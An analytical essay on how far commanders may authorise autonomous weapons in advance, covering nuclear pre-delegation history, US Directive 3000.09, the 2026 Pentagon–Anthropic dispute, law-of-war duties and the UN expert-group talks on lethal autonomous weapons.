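Bundy's warning depended on whether a loss of contact meant an attack. The 1959 instructions described a surprise attack in which immediate communications with the president had "become impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. An attack on Washington could cut communications, but so could a broken cable or bad radio conditions. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on US nuclear war plans at the time, later wrote that the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and that its commander had passed his authority down to subordinates, the practice Eisenhower had wanted to prevent. If such outages lasted an hour a day, about one false alarm in 24 would begin during an outage, even if the two were unrelated. In those cases, the requirement to confirm the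 attack would be the only safeguard left.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, doubted this safeguard was good enough. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. But in March 1964 he recommended updated instructions to President Lyndon Johnson, who approved them believing they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

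Four years later Johnson's advisers found a more serious flaw. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a meeting on 14 October 1968 about what would happen if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The revised instructions allowed a limited response against the country that had attacked and required a conventional response to a conventional attack. Johnson approved them the next day.

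The main US nuclear war plan of 1960 treated the Soviet Union and China as a single enemy, but a later version allowed the president to spare either country. The instructions for use if the president was missing apparently did not allow this until 1968. So the government had corrected the plan it expected to use but left the old assumption in the emergency instructions. Secrecy probably made this more likely, because even people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command could not freely discuss the advance authorisations.

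Nobody ever used the authority, so we cannot know how well the conditions would have worked. No commander started a war by mistake, but this is weak evidence for the conditions because the crisis they were written for never came. Three presidents kept the authority despite the objections, and they had a serious reason, since without it a strike on Washington might have prevented any response. But although Eisenhower himself drafted the conditions carefully, they did not stay sound for even ten years.

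Limits on conventional weapons should be easier to get right, because militaries can test them in trials and learn from real attacks. The conditions set for rare emergencies, such as a lost link combined with a navigation failure, are harder to check. Like the nuclear instructions, they may go untested until an emergency happens.

### The letter and the spirit

To supplement the written instructions, Eisenhower asked Thomas Gates, then deputy defence secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. He wanted them to understand the rules' purpose so that they would recognise a case the drafters had missed. Burr also notes that Eisenhower was very confident the commanders would not overstep their authority.

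A human subordinate who understands a rule's purpose can refuse to act when a case fits the rule but not the purpose. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm to his superiors, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five. Human judgement can also make things worse, and Bundy feared a commander who would use too much initiative. A machine will not start a war out of anger or panic, but it will attack whenever its conditions are met.

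In the valley example, suppose that at ten somebody cancels the noon flight that the attacks were meant to protect. At 10.40 the weapon finds a radar with nobody nearby. The limits still allow an attack, even though it would no longer serve the purpose for which the commander approved it. A human crew that heard about the cancellation would probably ask whether to go ahead. The staff could have required the weapon to receive a signal that the flight was still on before attacking, but only if it had a working link and they had thought of this at eight. A commander therefore has reason to give a machine a smaller area and a shorter window than they would give a human crew with the same mission.

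## What does the US directive on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09 is the main policy governing US weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with the current text on 25 January 2023. The directive sets requirements for designing and using these weapons, and top Pentagon officials must approve some of the weapons. It sets no maximum area or duration and doesn't list permitted targets, so commanders choose those limits.

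The directive covers armed vehicles and guided munitions, including those that apply non-lethal force. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. Mines also attack whatever sets them off without anyone approving the explosion, but older rules already cover them.

### Judgement, time and area

Under the directive's central clause, a weapon's design must give commanders and operators the means to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "The use of force" covers more than a single shot. In the valley example, the commander exercises judgement at eight o'clock by choosing the area, time window and target class, but the clause leaves open whether that is enough. The glossary lists 17 terms, including "operator" but not "appropriate".

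The directive also requires people who authorise or operate the weapon to use it with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, however well the weapon is designed.

The clause on time and area requires a weapon to stop or get an operator's input if it cannot keep an engagement within the intended limits. This protects the limits from errors by the machine, but the clause doesn't require the limits themselves to be sensible. If a commander wants a weapon to search for and attack targets across a whole province for a week, a weapon that does so complies with the clause. Any objection would have to come from the law of war, the rules of engagement or the officials who review the weapon.

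Operators must also be able to understand the controls. The interface has to show which actions they perform and which the system performs, display the system's status, and make clear how to switch functions on and off. If a munition will lose its radio link, its crew needs most of this information before launch, for instance to check what the munition will do when it cannot reliably determine its position.

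### When does the operator select the target?

The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An operator who names only a model of tank has identified neither, so the weapon has to select the targets, which makes it autonomous even if its software recognises that model perfectly.

The munition in the valley may attack any air-defence radar it finds, so it is an autonomous weapon. If staff had located one radar at 7.50 and sent the same munition to destroy only that radar, they would have been using it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

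Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The case raises the question of whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one.

A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the scattered tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If other tanks of the same model are in that circle, the drones probably can't tell which ones belonged to the formation. The operator chose a particular group, but the drones would then attack any tank of this model in the area.

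The directive treats homing missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics to keep the seeker to the selected targets. Crews could hardly do that across 300 square kilometres unless they knew that no other tanks were there, so the swarm should probably count as autonomous. But the directive does not specify how closely a group must stay together, and Just Security calls on the Pentagon to clarify this.

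The classification also depends on how the weapon's owners intend to use it. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously, although militaries field them as semi-autonomous. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Changing that procedure could move the same drone into another category.

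The directive partly deals with this problem. A weapon needs senior review if it has any mode in which it is intended to act autonomously, unless another exemption applies. Combatant commanders, the officers who lead US forces in a region or a field such as special operations, need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions. But the owners of a weapon that could select targets can classify it as semi-autonomous and avoid the review if they say they do not intend to use that ability.

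### Two approvals

Senior review takes place twice, before formal development and before fielding. The reviewers check different things each time:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
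| Human judgement | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of the risks to them | No separate item |
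| Failures | The design minimises them, and test plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and somebody will monitor it in service |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

The second list omits the items on time, area and risks to non-targets, though the general testing requirements still cover time and area. Reviewers would still do better to confirm both at the end, when they have test results, than to rely on commitments made in the design years earlier.

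Formal development usually begins after engineers complete a preliminary design, so researchers can build early prototypes without senior approval. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. But a prototype counts as fielded once troops have it for operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling the weapon experimental.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the reviewers approved. A radar-hunting weapon approved for open desert might need another review before forces use it over a city. It is harder to tell when software updates require new reviews. If engineers retrain a controller every month, no single change may be substantial, yet after two years the controller could behave very differently. A working group of Pentagon officials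 can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks and engage only equipment, as Phalanx does when it fires at missiles. The third is supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by engaging equipment. The fourth is autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which seems to include jammers.

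The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. Read literally, it would allow an armed drone boat supervised by an operator to defend itself against an approaching vessel, even if there were ten minutes to ask the operator for a decision. The vessel would presumably count as equipment even with a crew aboard. There is a reasonable case for letting robots defend themselves, but the strongest reason for authorising fire in advance is the need for speed, which may not apply here.

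Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the clause on human judgement still applies. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require officials to record why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding.

None of the four exemptions covers the munition in the valley, because it selects and destroys its own targets and is attacking rather than defending. Adding a radio link and a supervisor would not make it exempt. Unless an earlier approval covered it, the munition would need both reviews or a waiver.

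The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for the waiver or require the Pentagon to tell the public about it. The waiver covers only the review, so the requirements for design, testing and legal advice remain. But officials outside the programme check that work during the senior review, so waiving it leaves the service that wants the weapon with more of the responsibility for deciding whether it is ready.

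### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive defines autonomous weapons and sets out a process for getting one approved, in which reviewers can approve or refuse. It does not require a person to select each target or specific group of targets, which is what having a human "in the loop" usually means. In mid-2026 a defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase.

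The official may have meant something looser. In another statement, obtained by Bloomberg and included in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Ordering a launch is arguably such a decision. If so, the valley munition has a human in the loop even though nobody looks at the radar before the munition strikes. But then so does almost any weapon, including Phalanx in its automatic mode.

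The same statement also claimed that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. This may well be true of current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon had not directly denied deploying one. It also argued that a natural reading of the directive shows that no such weapon is currently authorised. That inference goes too far, because the directive describes a procedure and does not list which weapons have passed it.

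Under the present directive, the Pentagon can field a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself without rewriting its rules. It needs approval from three officials before development and three before fielding, two of whom are the same both times. This matters to anyone who relies on these assurances, because a member of Congress might reasonably think the rules would have to change first.

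### How much judgement is appropriate?

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgement depends on factors including the weapon's operating environment, its function, the time available and the ways it might fail. Defenders of a standard that varies with the weapon include Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive; Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update it; and Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official.

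There is a good argument against applying one fixed rule to all these weapons. A ship's crew with four seconds for each incoming missile can't study every one, so it has to exercise most of its judgement when it decides to switch the gun to automatic. A force hunting a parked launcher may have time for a person to check every target. A rule that required such checks could forbid the gun, and a rule loose enough to allow the gun would let the force attack launchers without anyone checking them first.

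Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the Pentagon has left the standard undefined. Without a definition, it is very hard to show that anyone has broken the standard. Suppose that reviewers approve a munition for one-hour windows and later for 24-hour windows. In the earlier example of the empty road, the probability that the road was still empty would be about 85% after one hour and 2% after 24. By the end of the longer window, the commander's judgement about civilians on the road would be almost worthless, but nothing in the directive establishes that the second approval was a mistake.

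Courts have long applied flexible words such as "reasonable", and they publish their decisions, so people can learn from earlier cases what the word requires. The Pentagon's reviews give the public no comparable body of cases. The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", is equally ambiguous according to Just Security, so adopting it would not solve the problem by itself. The Pentagon could keep its flexible standard and still require every approval to state a maximum area, time window and target class. Reviewers would then have to say what they considered appropriate for that weapon, and someone could check whether forces had stayed within those limits.

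Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision of the directive, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He also thought Congress should put the central role of humans in decisions about force into law. These views are consistent, because even a reliable weapon does not replace human judgement. A perfectly reliable munition would still attack the radar in the valley after somebody had cancelled the flight that the attack was meant to protect.

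A Senate defence bill in 2026 would have forbidden the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it did not define those levels, according to NOTUS. Putting the phrase into law would make it harder for the Pentagon to abandon but would not clarify how to apply it.

### The public record of reviews

In 2019, seven years after the directive first came out, Pentagon officials said that no weapon had yet required senior review. The services may not have planned any weapons outside the exemptions, or they may have designed and classified their weapons to stay within them. The latter isn't necessarily evasion, because if the prospect of a review persuades a service to keep an operator in charge of selecting targets, the directive has still influenced the weapon's design.

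Very little information has become public since then. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a completed review, a refusal or a waiver. The directive does not require it to, and some weapons programmes are secret, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that no reviews have taken place.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives some indirect evidence of how closely weapons developers follow Pentagon guidance. The survey, published in October 2026, covered officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three did not know whether anyone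 would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI, and it requires monitoring. The answers to the GAO's survey do not show that anyone broke the directive, because the ten projects included tools for surveillance and tactical decisions as well as weapons, some were at an early stage, and the principles in the survey came from a non-binding 2021 memo. The Pentagon office that helps staff learn the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. If programmes cannot get advice on the directive's requirements, senior reviewers are likely to receive weaker evidence that a weapon meets them.

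### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, quarrelled over whether a supplier could impose stricter limits than the government's own. The military already used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5.01 p.m. on 27 February to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

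Amodei refused the day before the deadline. Anthropic said in a statement that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). DW reported that Amodei argued AI was not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control.

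The directive does not require a human in the loop. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was stricter, because it ruled out weapons that the directive allows after review. The Pentagon also objected to a supplier being able to stop a military operation, and this objection would have applied even if Anthropic's limits had matched the directive's.

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority considered the designation reasonable and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's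 blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. If the ruling stands, suppliers will find it harder to insist on their own limits, and the Pentagon's limits will matter more.

### Which text is in force?

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how US forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Faster warfare and adversaries' progress, it says, may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

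This doctrine is subject to the directive, which requires joint doctrine on autonomous weapons to comply with it. A weapon that attacked by itself while a person monitored it would still need senior review, unless it qualified for an exemption. It is less clear whether software that only recommends or assigns targets would need that review, and CSIS has proposed widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands other weapons.

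The White House ordered the update of the directive in memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 and required annual reviews afterward. The 2012 version had lasted more than ten years. Annual reviews would help the policy keep up with the technology, but they would also give officials a chance each year to loosen it.

The memorandum's instructions could support either a stricter or a looser directive. It calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer senior reviews. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A munition without a radio link would not meet that definition after launch, unless its built-in rules for breaking off an attack count as corrective action. The memorandum is much clearer on the question raised by the Anthropic dispute. It orders agencies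 to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text appears to be still in force. The Pentagon could conceivably have approved a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. An internal memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon wants Congress to give the command powers to buy equipment, much as the armed services do. The current directive, which predates these plans, would bind the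 new command as it binds every combatant command. But under the directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit new weapons for senior review, so a revision would need to make clear who submits the weapons that the new command develops.

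## What do the law of war and the treaty talks require of such limits?

The law of war puts duties on the people who plan and order attacks but, like Directive 3000.09, sets no maximum area or time window for a weapon that selects its own targets. Most of these duties appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but accepts that many of its rules bind every state as customary law. The rules were written for people who could usually name what they were attacking, and lawyers have to work out from them what limits an autonomous weapon needs.

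### Duties before and during an attack

The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A military radar almost always qualifies. A bridge may qualify only while a column of tanks has to cross it. Soldiers who are surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, are also protected from attack.

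Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law sets no formula for comparing the two, so somebody has to weigh them.

Under the duty of precautions, planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as possible, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. Britain and several other states have declared that "feasible" means practically possible, considering both military and humanitarian factors.

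### How large can one attack be?

All these duties apply to "an attack", so what they require depends on what counts as one. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, without specifying their size or duration. The commander might need to judge a week-long search over a province only once if it counts as one attack, but must judge each strike if every strike is a separate attack.

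Some states have supported the broader reading. When Britain and others joined the protocol, they declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. A commander who sends ten munitions to open a corridor for aircraft could therefore count the value of the corridor, which may be greater than the value of ten separate radars.

The protocol also forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. This rule may not apply directly to an autonomous munition, which does not shell the ground between its targets. But the reason for the rule does apply, because treating separate targets as one can lead an attacker to overlook the civilians around each.

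Suppose a radar is equally likely to be in any of ten places in the valley. Nine have nobody nearby, and the tenth is next to a clinic, where a strike would kill all 20 people inside. The expected number of deaths is two. A commander who would accept two deaths to destroy the radar, but not 20, could approve strikes anywhere in the valley based on that average, and so authorise a strike next to the clinic that they would have refused. Staff can prevent this by excluding the area around the clinic, so that every permitted strike is acceptable.

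This suggests a better test than counting hours or square kilometres. An authorisation is too wide if it permits a foreseeable strike that the commander would have rejected as unlawful if someone had described it beforehand. The protocol does not state this test, but it fits the purpose of the duties. It also explains why a large area of open sea may be easier to judge than a single street.

### A strike two hours after launch

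Suppose the munition takes off at 8.40 and strikes a radar at 10.40. The argument that this can be lawful starts from the wording of the proportionality rule, which concerns "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, both of which are forecasts. Several states have also declared that commanders must decide using the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a commander does not break the law merely because events turn out differently.

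Missiles already involve the same delay. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes two hours to reach a building 1,600 kilometres away, and without a data link nobody can redirect it. If staff photographed the valley road at 8.40 and found it empty, the chance that it will still be empty at 10.40 is 72% under the earlier model of traffic. If a strike on a busy road would kill four people, the expected number of deaths is about 1.1, which the commander can weigh before launch.

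However, the cruise missile is aimed at one known building, so staff can study who lives nearby and when they are usually at home. The munition's crew does not know where the radar will be, so it has to forecast who will be nearby for every place the munition may strike. The missile comparison shows that a two-hour delay need not make an attack unlawful, but it gives much weaker support for choosing a rule for what to attack instead of a specific target.

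Mines are a closer comparison, since whoever lays them does not know what will set them off, but treaties limit them strictly. A 1907 treaty required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. In 1996 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, agreed that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance must destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether. Anyone who cites mines as a precedent for attacks authorised in advance should therefore accept that autonomous weapons may need special limits too.

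The opposing argument is that some of the facts needed to verify a target do not exist at launch. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the particular target. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object selected for attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. In the valley, the commander can decide at eight that enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, and engineers can test how reliably the sensor recognises them. But the munition does not gather information about this particular radar, or single it out, until 10.40.

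Proportionality raises a similar problem. The expected harm rises when the ambulance parks beside the radar at 10.35. If somebody cancels the noon flight at ten, the military advantage falls, though destroying the radar may still be worth something. Five civilian deaths that might have been proportionate to protect the flight could be excessive once it is cancelled. The commander can allow in advance for the probability of either change, but only someone who knows that it has happened can weigh the strike as it now stands.

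The duty to cancel is the hardest to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can contact. A convincing reading of the duty starts with the choice of weapon. If a munition with a working link would have served equally well, choosing one that nobody can recall is hard to justify under the duty to take all feasible precautions. If the enemy was sure to jam the link, the commander still had to consider a shorter window, or a launch at 10.10 instead of 8.40. One could also argue that the duty never arises because nothing "becomes apparent" if nobody is watching, but this reading is less convincing because it would reward commanders for not looking.

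Suppose a reconnaissance drone sees families entering the valley at 10.10. The staff now know the attack should stop, but they cannot stop it. Whether the commander broke the law depends on what was foreseeable at 8.40. If the families had been using the valley every morning, the window was badly chosen. If they were fleeing an unforeseeable fire, the decision to launch may have been lawful even though the strike kills them.

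On balance, the law seems to let a commander base a judgement on forecast conditions, but only if the forecast is good enough to cover each strike. A forecast may well be good enough for a two-hour flight over an empty desert. Over a town, the commander would have to know so much about every street that it would often be easier to find a particular target first.

### The limits that governments and the Red Cross have proposed

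In 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC grouped possible controls into three types, covering the weapon's parameters of use, its surroundings, and how people supervise and interact with it. They recommended combining them, since each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. In May 2021 the ICRC made proposals for a treaty based on this approach. China submitted criteria for "unacceptable" autonomous weapons to the UN expert group in 2022. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The expert group's draft of December 2025 went further than the US and Chinese documents in specifying limits on use.

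| Proposal | Targets | Time, area and scale | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | No use against people; limits on types of target, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature | Limits on duration, area and scale, and on situations of use, such as places without civilians | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation |
| China, 2022 | Rejects weapons that kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets | None | Rejects weapons with no human control during the whole task, or that nobody can stop |
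| US-led declaration, 2023 | None | None, but uses must be explicit and well defined | Trained users, senior oversight, and the ability to deactivate systems that misbehave |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Limits on types of target; military objects only | A defined perimeter, and limits on duration, area and number of engagements | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control; timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct or similar mechanism |

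None of the four sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. This is defensible, because an hour may be too long beside a school and unnecessarily short at sea. But if a promise to limit duration includes no test for how short it should be, almost the whole decision is left to the commander.

In 2021 the ICRC also proposed banning weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It treats attacks on people separately because it is very hard for a sensor to tell a fighter from a civilian, or to recognise that a fighter has surrendered. In August 2026 the ICRC said it was hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It also warned that police forces or criminals might acquire such weapons. Its proposed ban on using them against people covers weapons triggered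 by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the phrase the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses to define them.

China's criteria would ban few weapons, even though they look strict. Besides the features in the table, the list includes a lethal payload and the ability to learn and expand the weapon's functions beyond human expectations. The list reads most naturally as requiring all five features for a weapon to be unacceptable. A munition with an off switch would then not be banned, nor would one whose software never learned after launch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation.

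The US-led declaration is voluntary and covers far more than weapons. It requires well-defined uses, but the valley munition would meet that requirement if someone had defined its task and tested it for that task. A state could follow the declaration completely and still authorise a week-long search.

### What became of the expert group's text

The expert group finished its report on 5 September 2026, after its members had spent years debating when human judgement has to take place. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking states whether people could exercise control before a system selects and attacks a target. Both sides of that debate could read the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as supporting their position.

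The group did make progress on the definition. Under the December draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets, so pre-delegation does not exempt it. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained in September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. That makes it harder than under the US directive to exclude a weapon by declaring that it will be used differently. A weapon sent against a particular formation that people have identified can still fall outside the definition.

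States also disagreed about whether the definition should include the moment of attack. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to adding it because the essential question was who determined the target. That reasoning makes sense for a missile aimed at a building, but it would be less convincing if a formation had scattered among civilian traffic since someone selected it.

In the last week the chair tried to make the draft acceptable to everyone. He removed a paragraph partly about the manufacture of such weapons and replaced vaguer terms such as "substantially" with "material", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland called the result a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against weakening it further.

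Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text further. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of weapons. It still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's list of what survived does not mention the December draft's limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements.

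The US and Russian delegations also removed a requirement that a person check certain military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays the Washington Post. They worked on the text in closed session for about 15 hours, with about ten lawyers on each side. For attacks authorised in advance, this may be the most important cut, because a duty to check each target before the strike would rule out any munition that finds its targets after losing contact, however tight its limits. Supporters of such weapons therefore had good reason to oppose the clause, but its removal leaves open what should replace it.

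The references to control and judgement that remain in the text may impose few obligations. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the group that these references created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. It also read "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that each state already had.

### Two more years of talks

The two-year mandate that governments agreed in November at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva also lets the experts recommend whether the new instrument should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to start treaty negotiations. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, so the outcome tends towards what the most reluctant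 party will accept.

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. According to the peace organisation WILPF, just over 40 states backed negotiations on the basis of the expert group's draft at the start of the group's March session, and more than 70 did by the end of the week. Human Rights Watch counted 76 by September, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are about 55% of the parties, which would be enough to win a majority vote but is not enough under a consensus rule.

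Votes in the UN General Assembly have been much more lopsided. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, Fakti.bg reports. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions show broad political support but cannot oblige a state to accept limits. A government may vote for a general call in New York and oppose particular wording in Geneva.

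Austria argued in September that states need legal clarity, because many different national interpretations could undermine international law. At the same meeting, Russia said that existing law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Both positions appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

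Russia is right that existing law applies, but that law does not settle the size of an attack. If each state decides the form of control, it also decides how long one judgement stays valid. The binding treaty Austria argues for would bring little clarity if it merely required "context-appropriate" control, so the wording of the limits matters as much as their legal status.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). An Associated Press report in Mint attributes the US and Russian position to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. But diplomats accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks in November, while the US delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the Guardian's reporting.

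The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. Yet Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes France and Germany joining an earlier statement that the draft was ready for negotiation. Both accounts can be true, since a government can want to negotiate a text without wanting it to be binding. The Ukrainian report lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. If the protocol used China's own narrow criteria, it might restrict China very little.

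Until at least 2028, the limits on an autonomous weapon's area, time window and target class will depend on existing law and national policy. States could negotiate a treaty outside the convention without needing Russian or US consent, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. The treaty would bind only the states that joined, and several of the main developers of these weapons probably would not join.

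### Who answers for a mistake inside the limits?

If the munition obeys every limit at 10.40 and kills three civilians sheltering behind the radar, it is possible that nobody has broken the law. As with an attack by a human crew, the law accepts some civilian deaths if the attack was proportionate and the attackers took feasible precautions. Investigators would have to ask whether the commander's forecast was reasonable at the time.

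If the forecast was careless, the state may have violated the law of war and may owe compensation. Convicting the commander of a crime is much harder. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that the accused launched an attack knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. An officer who failed to ask about the families in the valley may have been negligent but lacked that knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but this rule is little help because a munition cannot commit a crime.

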